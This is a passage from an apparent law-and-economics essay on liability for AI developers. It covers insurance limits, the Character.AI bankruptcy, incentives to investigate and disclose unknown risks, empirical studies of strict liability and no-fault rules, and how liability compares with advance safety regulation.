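Most of these exclusions affect businesses that use AI. The companies that develop the largest models mainly struggle to get enough cover. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that specialist insurers put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Munich Re offers a policy that covers up to $50m for mistakes by AI models. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, said that the biggest developers were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist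 on planet Earth". He and the other specialist insurers hope to fill this gap, so they have an interest in drawing attention to it.

Trout's $200bn figure is 4,000 times Munich Re's limit. A pool of insurers could offer more cover than one company can, and a legal cap on liability might encourage insurers to form one. Until they do, requiring full insurance would work much like a ban on the most dangerous models, except for developers rich enough to insure themselves. Weil would accept that result, but some people in the industry want the US government to back AI companies' liabilities instead.

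### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI (legally Character Technologies), the chatbot company that families sued after their children's suicides, later filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) on its website. Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code protects a company from its creditors and lets it keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale.

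Investors valued Character.AI at $1bn in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). On 2 December 2026, the company announced the results of its auction. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that a new company called Smirks and Pangs would pay $24.7m in cash for the app and the business, and that Disney would pay $20m to license the technology. In its own announcement, Character.AI valued the Smirks and Pangs bid at over $32m, including non-cash items. A judge still had to approve both deals, with a hearing due on 7 December.

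Character.ai's bankruptcy isn't a simple case of the judgment-proof problem, because no court had ordered the company to pay damages larger than its assets. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes its chief executive, who blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The company was also losing $8m to $9m a month, and Google had hired its founders. The lawsuits may have contributed, but the company might have failed without them.

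The bankruptcy does show how little money may be left for victims. The two sales would bring in $44.7m in cash, but in an American bankruptcy, people with injury claims usually share only what remains after the company has paid its secured lenders and the costs of the case. Character.AI and Google agreed early in 2026 to settle several of the families' lawsuits, so those families may not have had to depend on the start-up's money alone. Other private lawsuits were still pending in December.

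Much of the company's value had already left with its employees. Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, a Swedish article that draws on reporting by Reuters, says that 66 of the company's 86 employees had moved to Disney, which was expected to pay them $180m over three years. That is about four times the cash from the sales, and none of it goes to the company's creditors. Officials from 41 states objected that Disney's hiring had discouraged other bidders. The judge let the sale process continue but postponed a decision on terms that would release Disney and the former employees from legal claims.

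A start-up whose main assets are its staff and its software can lose most of its value long before a lawsuit ends. Compulsory insurance would have given the families a separate source of money, if an insurer had been willing to cover the developer. Insurers can now use form CG 40 47 to exclude injuries caused by a chatbot.

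## Which rule makes developers look for unknown dangers and report them?

Insurers can charge only for dangers that somebody has found. When the delivery robot broke the passer-by's hip, nobody knew of a test that would have exposed the fault, but the company might have found one if it had expected to pay damages for not looking. The prospect of lawsuits can make a developer search for dangers, but it can also make the developer avoid finding them or writing them down.

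### Paying for a danger nobody knew about

Liability for dangers that nobody had discovered can give companies a reason to do research, according to a German textbook by Schäfer and Ott, discussed by Faure, Visscher and Weber in *Liability for Unknown Risks*. But Schäfer and Ott also say that a company can't base its precautions on something it doesn't know, so liability might only frighten it out of useful work. Finsinger and Simon, whom Faure and colleagues quote, add that producers are the first to learn of such dangers. Page, a law professor, would impose strict liability for dangers in a product's design or nature that nobody knew of at the time of sale, partly as "a modest incentive" to make products safer.

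Suppose a developer has run the $2m testing programme from the earlier example, which leaves a 4% risk of a $100m accident, and the release is valuable enough to go ahead in any case. The 4% is the average of two equally likely cases. Either the system has a hidden flaw and the risk is 7%, or it has no flaw and the risk is 1%. Fixing the flaw costs $4m and brings the risk down to 1%. The developer shouldn't apply the fix without knowing whether the flaw exists, because it would prevent only $3m of harm on average.

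A $600,000 study would show whether the flaw exists. Half the time, it would lead to a $4m fix that prevents $6m of harm, so the study is worth $1m on average and society gains $400,000 from it. If the study cost $1.2m, it wouldn't be worth doing.

Shavell analysed decisions like this in a 1992 article that Faure and colleagues summarise. A strictly liable developer expects to pay $4m without the study and $3.6m with it, including the study, the possible fix and the remaining accidents, so it does the study. It would turn down the $1.2m study, which would raise its expected total to $4.2m.

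Under negligence, whether a developer studies its system for unknown dangers depends on what knowledge the court expects of it. If the court considers only what the developer knew, a developer that skips the study owes nothing, while one that does it expects to spend $2.6m on the study and the possible fix, so the developer will prefer not to know. If the court considers what the developer should have known, a developer that skips a worthwhile study must pay for accidents if the system is flawed. Skipping the study then has an expected cost of $3.5m (half of 7% of $100m), which is more than $2.6m, so the developer does the study.

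A court might instead judge the developer by what experts know at the time of the trial. The developer would again pay for the $600,000 study, but would now pay for the $1.2m one too, because $3.2m for the study and the possible fix is less than $3.5m.

| Rule | Does the $600,000 study? | Does the $1.2m study? |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | Yes | No |
| Strict liability | Yes | No |
| Negligence, if courts ask what the developer knew | No | No |
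| Negligence, if courts ask what it should have known | Yes | No |
| Negligence, if courts ask what experts know by the trial | Yes | Yes |
| Strict liability with an excuse for any danger missing from published science | No | No |

A rule based on what the developer should have known works only if courts can tell which research was worthwhile. Courts don't have to decide this under strict liability. If victims could persuade a court only 70% of the time that the developer should have done the $600,000 study, the developer would expect to pay $2.45m without the study and would skip it.

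### When hindsight helps

According to Faure and colleagues, Ben-Shahar argues in the 1998 version of his article on hindsight that a company may do research even if courts judge it only by what people knew when it acted. His reason is that the research might show that the product is safer than the company thought. If the results are bad, the company may try to keep them secret.

In the example, suppose a reassuring result would let the developer safely skip $1.4m of other tests. This would save $700,000 on average, so the developer would pay for the $600,000 study if it could hide a bad result. It would then sometimes release a system that it knew was flawed. Shavell's analysis assumes that a developer acts on bad news. If the developer had to act on bad news, the study would leave it $1.9m worse off on average, so it wouldn't do the study.

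Judging companies by hindsight removes the benefit of staying ignorant. But it can lead them to spend too much on research and precautions, because escaping liability altogether is worth more to a company than the harm its spending prevents. Faure and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better.

Companies may also respond by not releasing new products. Peter Huber argued in 1985 that a manufacturer might keep selling an old product with familiar dangers instead of a safer new one, because the new one could have dangers nobody had found. Likewise, a developer might keep an old chatbot in service even though a newer model would probably give fewer harmful answers. Faure and colleagues cite a case in which manufacturers agreed to supply a swine flu vaccine only after the US government agreed to be the sole defendant in any lawsuits over it.

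Some caution of this kind is useful. A developer may know that new models often behave in unexpected ways but be unable to predict how the next one will. If it expects to pay for unforeseen harm, it has a reason to release fewer models, or to release them first to a small group.

### The development-risk defence

A development-risk defence, such as the one in the European Union's product liability law, frees developers from liability for dangers that nobody could have discovered at the time. Its effect on research depends on what "could have discovered" means.

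If the defence covers every danger missing from published science, a developer gains by not adding to that science. In the example, its expected cost without the study would be $1m, from the 1% risk unrelated to the flaw. Doing the study would raise that cost to $3.6m.

Faure and colleagues would allow the defence only if the research needed to find the danger would have cost more than it was worth. Under that test, a leading AI company might have to know more than the published literature contains, because it can study its own models cheaply. A small firm that adapts somebody else's model might sometimes be excused even for a danger that specialists knew about. This test doesn't discourage worthwhile research, but it makes the court decide whether more research would have been worth the cost, which is the kind of question that strict liability avoids.

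Under the narrower defence, the passer-by recovers her $200,000 loss if the robot company could have found the fault at reasonable cost, even though nobody in the industry had found it. If the search would have cost too much, she still bears the loss. Holding the company liable in that case wouldn't make it search, though it might make it send out fewer robots.

### Test results as evidence

A study costs money, as does the fix, but it also leaves records that a plaintiff's lawyer may obtain. Ramakrishnan argues that these records can help prove that the product caused the injury and that the company knew of the danger, which can expose the company to punitive damages. The company can also use the records to show that it was careful, but he thinks the legal risk may still outweigh that benefit.

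The risk of public embarrassment already discourages companies from looking too hard for dangers. Regulators of cars, chemicals and consumer goods counter this by ordering tests, reports and recalls. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable system for AI development, although California and New York have passed laws requiring frontier developers to disclose their safety protocols. He sees no reason to think AI companies are much more selfless than other manufacturers, though he doesn't assume they act purely from self-interest.

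Strict liability removes some of the problem, because a plaintiff no longer needs the company's records to prove carelessness. But juries can still award punitive damages and large sums for pain and suffering, and they tend to award more if the company knew what might happen. Suppose the developer in the example does the study and makes the fix. If an accident happens anyway, the jury reads the report and adds $50m because the developer knew some danger remained. At a 1% risk of an accident, that adds $500,000 to the developer's expected cost, bringing it to $4.1m. The expected cost without the study is $4m, so a strictly liable developer skips research that would have benefited society.

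A legislature could abolish punitive damages, but Ramakrishnan thinks this would have a serious drawback, since compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to be careful.

He also argues that strict liability gives companies even more reason not to create evidence of causation, because that evidence is more valuable when a plaintiff doesn't have to prove fault. He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. A hosted service can keep logs that show who used the model for an attack. If an attacker runs a published copy, the victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used.

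In the earlier comparison, an accident cost $41m with a hosted model, including the cost of containing it, and $100m with published weights. At a 4% risk, a strictly liable developer expects to pay $1.64m if it hosts the model and $4m if it publishes the weights. But if publication left victims with only a 40% chance of proving causation, the developer's expected payment for publishing would fall to $1.6m, making it cheaper than hosting. Under negligence, a court might also find publication itself unreasonable. That risk gives the developer a reason to host, but only if courts are willing to make such a finding and victims can trace at least some of the harm.

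Ramakrishnan concludes that under either rule, fear of liability will to some extent discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. He finds this especially troubling for AI because society relies heavily on developers to find the risks, and some of the worst are not yet well understood.

His evidence comes mainly from lawsuits over toxic substances and other products, not from measurements of what AI companies do. OpenAI's review of its past agent runs is a partial counterexample, since such a review is likely to produce evidence against the company. But OpenAI was by then under heavy pressure from governments and the press, and a company that nobody suspects has less reason to start such a review.

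The same fear may delay action after a company has discovered a danger. In *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (2005), Ben-Shahar argues that product liability gives manufacturers poor incentives to recall products as risks emerge. Ramakrishnan describes a more extreme case, in which a developer learns that it has caused more harm than it can pay for. Before the lawsuits end, it may take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

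### What negligence trials reveal

In the 1990s, several countries considered reforming their medical malpractice laws, and doctors' organisations lobbied for strict liability, even though it would have made it easier for patients to win. In *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, Jacob and Shapira attribute this to doctors' concern for their reputations. Insurance usually covers the damages in a negligence case, but it doesn't protect a doctor's reputation when her patients and colleagues learn that a court found her work below standard.

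Jacob and Shapira argued in 2022 that a general advantage of negligence is the information its trials produce. To prove fault, a plaintiff has to find out what the defendant did, what it could have done and how it compares with others in its field. The public can use this to decide whom to deal with. Under strict liability, a trial mostly establishes that the defendant's activity caused the harm, which reveals little about whether the defendant is worse than its competitors.

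They think this partly answers the objection that negligence can't control activity levels. If customers avoid a company that a court has found careless, the company will do less business. They also accept that information only has this effect if it reaches many people, comes from a source those people trust, and convinces them that the company was to blame. Court cases can help with all three, but secret settlements prevent this, so they want judges to consider the public value of the information when deciding whether to keep a case confidential.

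But reputation doesn't solve the activity-level problem from the earlier example. A trial would clear the developer that ran the $2m programme, and the developer would still release a system that cost society more than it was worth. Customers may also care less about injuries to strangers than about their own safety. A hospital might stop using an unreliable diagnostic model, but people who order deliveries may not switch companies because a passer-by was injured.

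The publicity that Jacob and Shapira value also conflicts with the testing that Ramakrishnan wants to encourage. Lawyers can obtain an internal warning only if somebody wrote it down, and engineers who expect their memos to appear in the newspapers may write fewer of them.

### The allegations in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Ramakrishnan doubts that victims would stop investigating if the law made it easier for them to win, and cites the lawsuit over Adam Raine's suicide as evidence. The August 2025 complaint alleges that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman brought forward the launch of the GPT-4o model to 13 May 2024 to beat Google by a day. It also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to try to break the model.

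In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI said that its tests had covered users' mental health and that the model had passed. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article still treats the complaint's claims as allegations.

He isn't surprised that the complaint is so detailed. Punitive damages, and in practice damages for pain and suffering, depend on how badly the company seems to have behaved, so a plaintiff would have a reason to look for evidence of fault even if she could win compensation without it. He also thinks it may be morally wrong to make someone with a good claim pay for an investigation so that the public can learn from it.

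The case is an imperfect test of what would happen under strict liability. Raine's estate sued under current law, which gives it good reason to allege fault. A complaint also comes at the start of a lawsuit, before the defendant has to hand over its documents, and Jacob and Shapira are interested largely in what comes out later. Under strict liability, a company could admit that its chatbot caused a death and offer full compensation early, and many families would probably accept.

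But one determined plaintiff may be enough. Several other complaints against OpenAI over suicides and killings make similar allegations about the launch. One, filed by First County Bank in December 2025, also alleges that Microsoft approved the release knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

Strict liability would probably lose more information in ordinary cases. The woman with the broken hip would have little hope of punitive damages, so if she could recover her $200,000 without proving fault, she wouldn't pay an expert to examine how the company tested its robots.

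### Laws that would encourage testing and reporting

Legislators could try to keep the incentive to look for dangers while reducing the reasons to hide them:

| Remedy | Effect on prevention | Effect on victims |
|---|---|---|
| Barring incident reports from court | Makes it safer to investigate and share findings | May lose evidence, especially of fault |
| Requiring tests | Finds the dangers that the tests cover | Gain evidence, if they can see the results |
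| Requiring records | Makes decisions easier to check, if the records are honest | Gain evidence of fault and causation |
| Reducing damages for disclosure | Rewards early reports | Learn of the harm sooner, but may receive less |
| Adding damages for failure to investigate or disclose | Makes ignorance expensive | May receive more |

Barring reports from court would remove the $500,000 of expected punitive damages in the example, and the strictly liable developer would again choose to do the study. The bar suits strict liability better than negligence, because a victim who doesn't have to prove fault doesn't need the developer's analysis of its own mistakes, as long as she can still get the system's logs to prove causation. Under negligence, the report might be her best evidence. Under either rule, the public would lose some of the information that Jacob and Shapira want trials to produce.

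Reducing damages could achieve the same result without hiding the report. If the law ruled out punitive damages for a developer that promptly disclosed a danger and took reasonable steps to fix it, the developer would save the same $500,000 and victims would still receive full compensation. Reducing compensatory damages instead would take the developer's reward for disclosure out of the victims' compensation.

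Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider the opposite approach. A developer that loses a case would owe extra damages if it hadn't taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose the harm, or hadn't employed independent investigators. In the example, an extra $20m would add $800,000 to the expected cost of skipping the study, which is more than enough to change the decision. After a catastrophe, directors who hadn't employed such investigators could be personally liable. But both depend on a successful lawsuit, and a developer that hides an incident well may never face one.

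Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about records, arguing in *Catastrophic Liability* that thorough documentation makes AI development safer and reduces what responsible companies have to pay. They cite a study of nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good risk-management records can lower a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. They add that voluntary standards can influence court decisions, although following common practice isn't always enough to avoid liability. In 1932, for example, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for having no working radio receiver, even though many tugs had none.

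Their argument works best under negligence, where a careful company can use its records as a defence. Under strict liability, the records might lower its insurance premium or help it avoid punitive damages, but it would still have to compensate the victim. Records are also of little use if the company leaves out awkward facts. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts while companies complied with formal procedures.

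Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully overcome the incentive to stay ignorant. He wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks, with officials or independent experts checking their work. This requirement would apply whether or not a developer expects to benefit from knowing. It works less well for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. A developer that expects to pay for whatever goes wrong still has more reason to look for those dangers than one that only has to pass the required tests.

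## Does liability change behaviour in practice?

The ex ante justification predicts that people who expect to pay for harm will cause less of it. Economists have tested this on chemical plants, mines, factories and roads. Most of their studies compare more liability with less, so they provide little evidence on the choice between strict liability and negligence. The most direct comparison, of toxic spills in the United States, favours strict liability, but the result depends heavily on a statistical correction.

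### Toxic spills

Under the federal Superfund law of 1980, polluters are strictly liable for cleaning up the country's worst contaminated sites. Most states have passed "mini-Superfund" laws for other sites. Some of these laws also make polluters strictly liable, while others require the state to prove carelessness or worse. The number of states with strict liability rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin (1999) used these differences to test whether strict liability made firms more careful.

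The study counted the people injured in chemical spills at plants in each state from 1987 to 1995, using reports to the Environmental Protection Agency. The amount of each chemical spilled would have been more informative, but many reports left it out or gave it as zero. States averaged about 13 injuries a year, though the number varied greatly between them.

After allowing for each state's industry, population and politics, Alberini and Austin first found that states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as states with a negligence rule. When they also allowed for differences between states that don't change over time, the gap shrank to about 40 per cent.

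Their explanation is that bad spills lead states to adopt strict liability. A state's past spills and injuries strongly predicted whether it would have the rule. They therefore first estimated each state's probability of having strict liability from its previous year's spills, industry, education levels and other characteristics. Then they used that probability, instead of the state's actual law, to explain its injuries. On this analysis, strict liability roughly halved the number of injuries.

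The method is reliable only if the characteristics that predict the law have no other connection with injuries. Past injuries, one of these characteristics, probably do have another connection. A state with many old chemical plants may have a lot of injuries every year, while a state that has just had a freak accident will probably have fewer the next year, whatever its law. These two effects would bias the estimate in opposite directions.

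As a check, Alberini and Austin looked only at states with strict liability and found that injuries fell by about 2 per cent for each year the rule had been in force. They consider this broadly consistent with their main result, but at that rate injuries would take more than 30 years to halve. They also didn't control for nationwide changes from year to year in this check, so a general improvement in safety could look like an effect of the law.

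The laws also differ from the rule proposed for AI because they mainly make polluters pay for cleanup, and only some require compensation for victims. The 2002 version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* again found that strict liability made spills rarer and less severe. This is useful evidence for strict liability, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

In a 1987 government report, some industry representatives said strict liability had made firms more careful. Some insurers argued that it undermines the incentive to take care because a firm's care has no bearing on whether it is liable, but a careful firm still has fewer accidents to pay for.

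### Moving the danger to smaller firms

A company can also respond to liability by having somebody else do the dangerous work. Alberini and Austin describe how Allied Chemical stopped making the pesticide Kepone in 1973 and contracted the work out to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Both companies illegally discharged Kepone into the James River in Virginia. The government fined Life Sciences $3.8m but never collected the money, because the company was worth only $32.

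Alberini and Austin looked for signs that this was common. In states with strict liability, a 1 per cent increase in the number of manufacturing plants with fewer than 20 employees was associated with a 1.24 per cent increase in injuries, while the number of larger plants made no measurable difference. The pattern was reversed in states with negligence rules, where a 1 per cent increase in the number of larger plants was associated with 1.73 per cent more injuries and the number of small plants made no measurable difference.

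This is consistent with strict liability pushing dangerous work towards firms that couldn't pay for the harm. But a plant with 15 workers may belong to a rich company, and the spill reports rarely identified who was responsible. Another version of the paper suggests that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes without necessarily growing in number.

An AI developer could do something similar by licensing its model to a start-up that runs the riskiest agents. The developer would keep much of the profit, and the start-up would have few assets for victims to claim. A liability rule that covered only the company operating the agents would make this more attractive.

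### Workplace deaths

In the 1910s, nearly all American states replaced negligence liability with workers' compensation for injuries at work. Employers had to pay benefits whether or not they had been careless. Fishback (2006), in *The Irony of Reform*, calls this a form of strict liability, but the benefits covered only part of a worker's loss. Employers also had to pay workers who had been careless themselves, unlike under strict liability as Shavell defines it.

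The effect of workers' compensation laws on safety varied by industry. Fishback and Kantor (2000) review the main studies in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*. James Chelius examined deaths in machinery accidents in 26 states from 1900 to 1940 and found that the laws reduced them. When Buffum reanalysed the data with more control variables, the reduction was smaller and could have been due to chance. Chelius also had to divide deaths by the size of the labour force, which is a poor measure of how many hours people spent near dangerous machines.

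Coal mining became more dangerous under workers' compensation. Fishback studied the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930 and found that workers' compensation was associated with a 28 per cent higher death rate, after accounting for safety regulations, strikes, coal prices and the use of cutting machines. Buffum found a 19 per cent rise in a slightly different sample.

Fishback and Kantor attribute the difference to who could prevent the accidents. Mine owners paid coal loaders by the ton, so a miner could earn more by filling his car before he set new props to hold up the roof. Under negligence, if the roof fell on him, he would probably receive little or nothing because his employer could blame the miner's carelessness. Under workers' compensation, he would be compensated even if he had been careless. A mine supervisor might need a whole day to visit 60 men underground, so owners found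 it cheaper to pay for the extra injuries than to prevent them. In factories, a foreman could see 60 men in about two hours, and owners could put guards on the machines.

The mining result is partly due to compensating careless victims, rather than to strict liability itself. Before workers' compensation, many states had passed employers' liability laws, which kept the negligence standard but made it easier for workers to win lawsuits. Fishback found that these laws were associated with a 20 per cent higher death rate in coal mines. On the railroads, however, a similar federal law reduced accidents.

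The passer-by with the broken hip is less like the miner, because she could do little to avoid the robot and the company could change its software. A hospital that could easily catch a diagnostic model's mistakes is more like the miner, and might check less carefully if the developer had to pay for all of them.

Workers' compensation may still be saving lives. Moore and Viscusi (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 survey of American households with new official data on deaths at work. They estimated that without workers' compensation, the death rate at work would be more than 20 per cent higher. They argue that higher insurance premiums encourage employers to improve safety, and that this outweighs any carelessness among workers who expect benefits.

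This estimate compares workers' compensation with having no such scheme, not with negligence. Every state had a scheme by 1982, so Moore and Viscusi had to use differences in benefits to infer what would happen without one. Their result also applies only to deaths. Fishback and Kantor say most modern studies find that higher benefits lead to more non-fatal injuries, though some of the increase may come from workers reporting injuries they would once have ignored. Data on AI incidents could have the same problem, since victims who expect compensation have more reason to report incidents.

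### Road deaths under no-fault insurance

Some American states have instead reduced drivers' liability. Under no-fault motor insurance, an injured person's own insurer pays the medical bills and lost wages, and the law restricts lawsuits over injuries that fall below a threshold of seriousness. Hammitt and Rolph (1985), in *Limiting Liability for Automobile Accidents*, estimated that modest thresholds halved the number of people who successfully sued, and that the strictest might exclude nine-tenths of potential claimants.

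Using data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) estimated in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities* that the reduction in liability under no-fault laws raised road deaths by about 6 per cent. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, gives a figure of about 10 per cent. It suggests that some drivers may go a little faster, use older cars without air bags, or drive more often and further, so the effect could involve both care and activity levels.

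Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online publication, reports that some studies found more deaths after states adopted no-fault laws while others found no effect, and that this research may not have fully accounted for other causes of fatal accidents. There is also reason to doubt a large effect, because no-fault laws mainly restrict lawsuits over minor injuries, and the family of someone killed can usually still sue. To increase deaths, the laws would therefore have to make drivers less careful in general, including about accidents for which they remain liable.

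Compulsory insurance may also weaken deterrence. Cohen and Dehejia found that more car insurance led to more traffic deaths. *On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, found higher death rates in states that had raised the minimum cover drivers must buy. Compulsory insurance could likewise weaken deterrence for AI developers if premiums didn't reflect how careful each developer was.

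The evidence on no-fault laws compares negligence with less liability, so it can't show that strict liability would work better than negligence. But if the 6 per cent figure is right, it suggests that even people who risk their own lives by driving badly respond to the threat of a lawsuit.

### Whether product liability is worth its cost

Shavell's model provides much of the economic case for strict liability, but he is sceptical about liability for many products. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), he and Mitchell Polinsky argued that the benefits of product liability may be smaller than its costs, especially for widely sold products. A company with a dangerous product loses customers if they find out, and regulators may require it to make the product safer. Many victims already have insurance. They also estimated that society spends about a dollar on legal and administrative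 costs for every dollar that victims receive.

Markets can create strong incentives for safety where people know about a danger. According to Econlib's entry on job safety, American workers receive about $245bn a year (in 2004 dollars) in extra wages for risking injury, so an employer can save money by making the work safer.

The earlier example shows how much the argument depends on what a developer would do anyway. Suppose a release is valuable enough to go ahead under any rule. Without testing, the expected harm is $10m. Under strict liability, the developer pays $2m for the testing programme and $500,000 to have the logs read closely, which together reduce the expected harm to $3m. At a dollar of legal costs for each dollar of damages, lawsuits cost another $3m on average:

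| What the developer would do without liability | Harm prevented by liability | Extra spending on safety | Expected legal costs | Net effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | $7m | $2.5m | $3m | $1.5m gain |
| The $2m testing programme | $1m | $0.5m | $3m | $2.5m loss |

Polinsky and Shavell think many products are closer to the second row. They looked at research on three products that had led to many lawsuits (private aircraft, cars and childhood vaccines) and found no good evidence that liability had made these products safer.

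John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that this was too little evidence to conclude that liability fails to deter. They also thought Polinsky and Shavell had undervalued compensation and the chance for victims to hold a company to account. Goldberg and Zipursky seem right about the evidence, because federal agencies set safety standards for all three products, so the studies can't show what liability would do where regulation is weak. But the lack of evidence also makes it hard to defend liability as a way to prevent accidents. Their argument about accountability doesn't depend on deterrence, so this problem doesn't affect it.

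The case for liability is stronger when the victims are bystanders, because a company may lose few customers over injuries to strangers. In such cases a developer is more likely to fit the first row of the table, unless a regulator intervenes.

The result also depends on legal costs, which could be higher or lower under strict liability. If they were 50 cents per dollar of damages, the gain in the first row would double to $3m, while the second row would still show a loss of $1m.

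### Chatbot companies after lawsuits

Character.AI and OpenAI both changed their products for teenagers soon after families sued them:

| Lawsuit | Change by the company | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: Megan Garcia sues Character.AI over her son's suicide | The same week, it announces a pop-up with a suicide prevention line and new limits on content for under-18s | Newspapers cover the death widely |
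| December 2024: two Texas families sue Character.AI | Three days later, it announces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls | The Texas attorney general opens an investigation |
| August 2025: Adam Raine's family sues OpenAI | It introduces parental controls in September | Attorneys general from 44 states warn AI companies about harm to children |
| September 2025: more families sue Character.AI | In October, it announces that it will bar under-18s from open-ended chats from 25 November | Federal regulators question chatbot companies, and California passes a law on companion chatbots |

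The dates fit the idea that lawsuits make companies act, but they don't prove it. A teenager's death can lead to a lawsuit, newspaper stories and an investigation at about the same time, and any of these might prompt a company to change its product. When Character.AI announced its age limit, it mentioned questions from regulators and recent news reports. Companies also plan new features months ahead, so some of the changes might have happened anyway.

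Even if the lawsuits caused the changes, that wouldn't show that strict liability works better than negligence, because the families sued under existing law and alleged both negligence and defective design. A new setting also may not make anyone safer, since a teenager can give a false age or use another chatbot.

The changes also came after the harm, whereas the ex ante justification for liability is that it prevents harm. Lawsuits deter a company only if it expects them. Econlib's entry gives the example of asbestos, where liability came decades after workers were first exposed. The chatbot lawsuits came much sooner, so other developers have had a chance to learn from them.

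### How to test the effect on AI developers

The best test would compare similar companies under different liability rules, where the rules were chosen for reasons unrelated to the companies' safety. This is difficult with chatbots. If Rhode Island made developers strictly liable, a large developer would probably change its model for the whole country. Users in Rhode Island would then be no safer than users in Massachusetts, and a researcher comparing the two states might wrongly conclude that the law had done nothing.

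Delivery robots would be easier to study because a company can set different speeds and choose different routes in each city. A state could introduce strict liability first in a randomly chosen half of its cities and keep negligence in the others. Researchers could then compare injuries per delivery, the number of deliveries and spending on safety, to separate the effect on how much care companies take from the effect on how many deliveries they make. Researchers would need to count injuries from hospital records or the robots' own logs, because people might report more injuries once they could claim compensation without proving fault.

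A study of whether strict liability reduces injuries from delivery robots would have to be large. If robots injured one person in every 100,000 deliveries and strict liability cut that rate by 20 per cent, researchers would need about 35 million deliveries under strict liability and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They would need more if safety varied a lot between cities.

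Independent testers could ask each chatbot the same questions about suicide every week and record its answers. If an unexpected court ruling made some developers but not others liable for such conversations, researchers could see whether the liable developers' chatbots changed more than the rest, and whether their answers on unrelated dangers stayed the same. They would also have to check whether the chatbots had started refusing harmless questions. These tests would show whether behaviour changed, but researchers would need data on users to find out whether the change prevented any deaths.

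Neither study could measure the effect on catastrophes because they are too rare. Researchers could examine whether developers under strict liability spent more on preventing catastrophes or held back more releases, but they would have to rely on theory to estimate how much safer that made people.

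## Should liability replace safety rules set in advance, or support them?

The effect of a safety rule doesn't depend on how strongly developers respond to the threat of a lawsuit. But somebody has to decide what the rule should require, and developers usually know more about their systems than officials do. Many governments use both safety rules and liability. American drug companies, for example, must test a new medicine before they can sell it, and patients it injures can still sue.

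### Knowledge, money, lawsuits and cost

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and how much each method costs to run. Shavell concludes that governments are broadly right to leave most ordinary accidents to liability and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly. Frontier AI could cause both ordinary accidents and serious harm to health or the environment.

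Liability usually makes better use of developers' knowledge than rules set in advance, because a developer that expects to pay for accidents can choose its own precautions without an official having to identify them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that government agencies adopt new technology slowly and that Congress often underfunds them. He cites the outdated computer systems at the bureau that enforces American export controls on AI chips. But developers' knowledge is less of an advantage when nobody yet understands the danger well, as Ramakrishnan says of models that might evade human control.

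The ability to pay favours regulation of the largest risks, because a developer ignores any harm beyond what it could lose.

Developers may escape lawsuits over some harms more easily than others. The woman with the broken hip knows whose robot hit her. But if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, according to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. They add that tort law is poorly suited to harms such as election interference, which may not injure anyone physically or damage property.

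Either liability or safety rules set in advance can be cheaper to enforce. Shavell, in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, points out that courts examine a company's care only after harm, while regulators normally check it whether or not harm occurs. Suppose 100 releases each carry a 4% risk of an accident, an inspection costs $200,000 and a trial costs $3m. Inspecting every release costs $20m, while the four expected trials cost $12m. If each accident led to hundreds of trials, inspection would be cheaper.

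Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, compare people who cut down trees in their gardens with companies that pollute the air. Writing permits for every tree would be wasteful, but regulating air pollution is cheaper than having every victim sue. Regulators could fairly easily inspect the few companies that build the most capable AI models, but inspecting the thousands of firms that adapt those models would be harder.

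### Why a combination can work better

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell showed that liability and regulation can each fail when used alone. Regulators don't know enough about each company's risk, while liability is too weak a deterrent if companies might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

Suppose three developers can each choose to spend nothing, $2m or $5m on testing, which leaves a 10%, 4% or 2% risk of an accident, respectively. An accident would cause losses of $20m for one developer's release, $100m for another's and $600m for the third's. All three releases are valuable enough to go ahead. Victims can recover their losses in only 30% of accidents, and the regulator can't tell the developers apart, so it must set the same rule for all of them.

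| | Testing if the harm would be $20m | Testing if the harm would be $100m | Testing if the harm would be $600m | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
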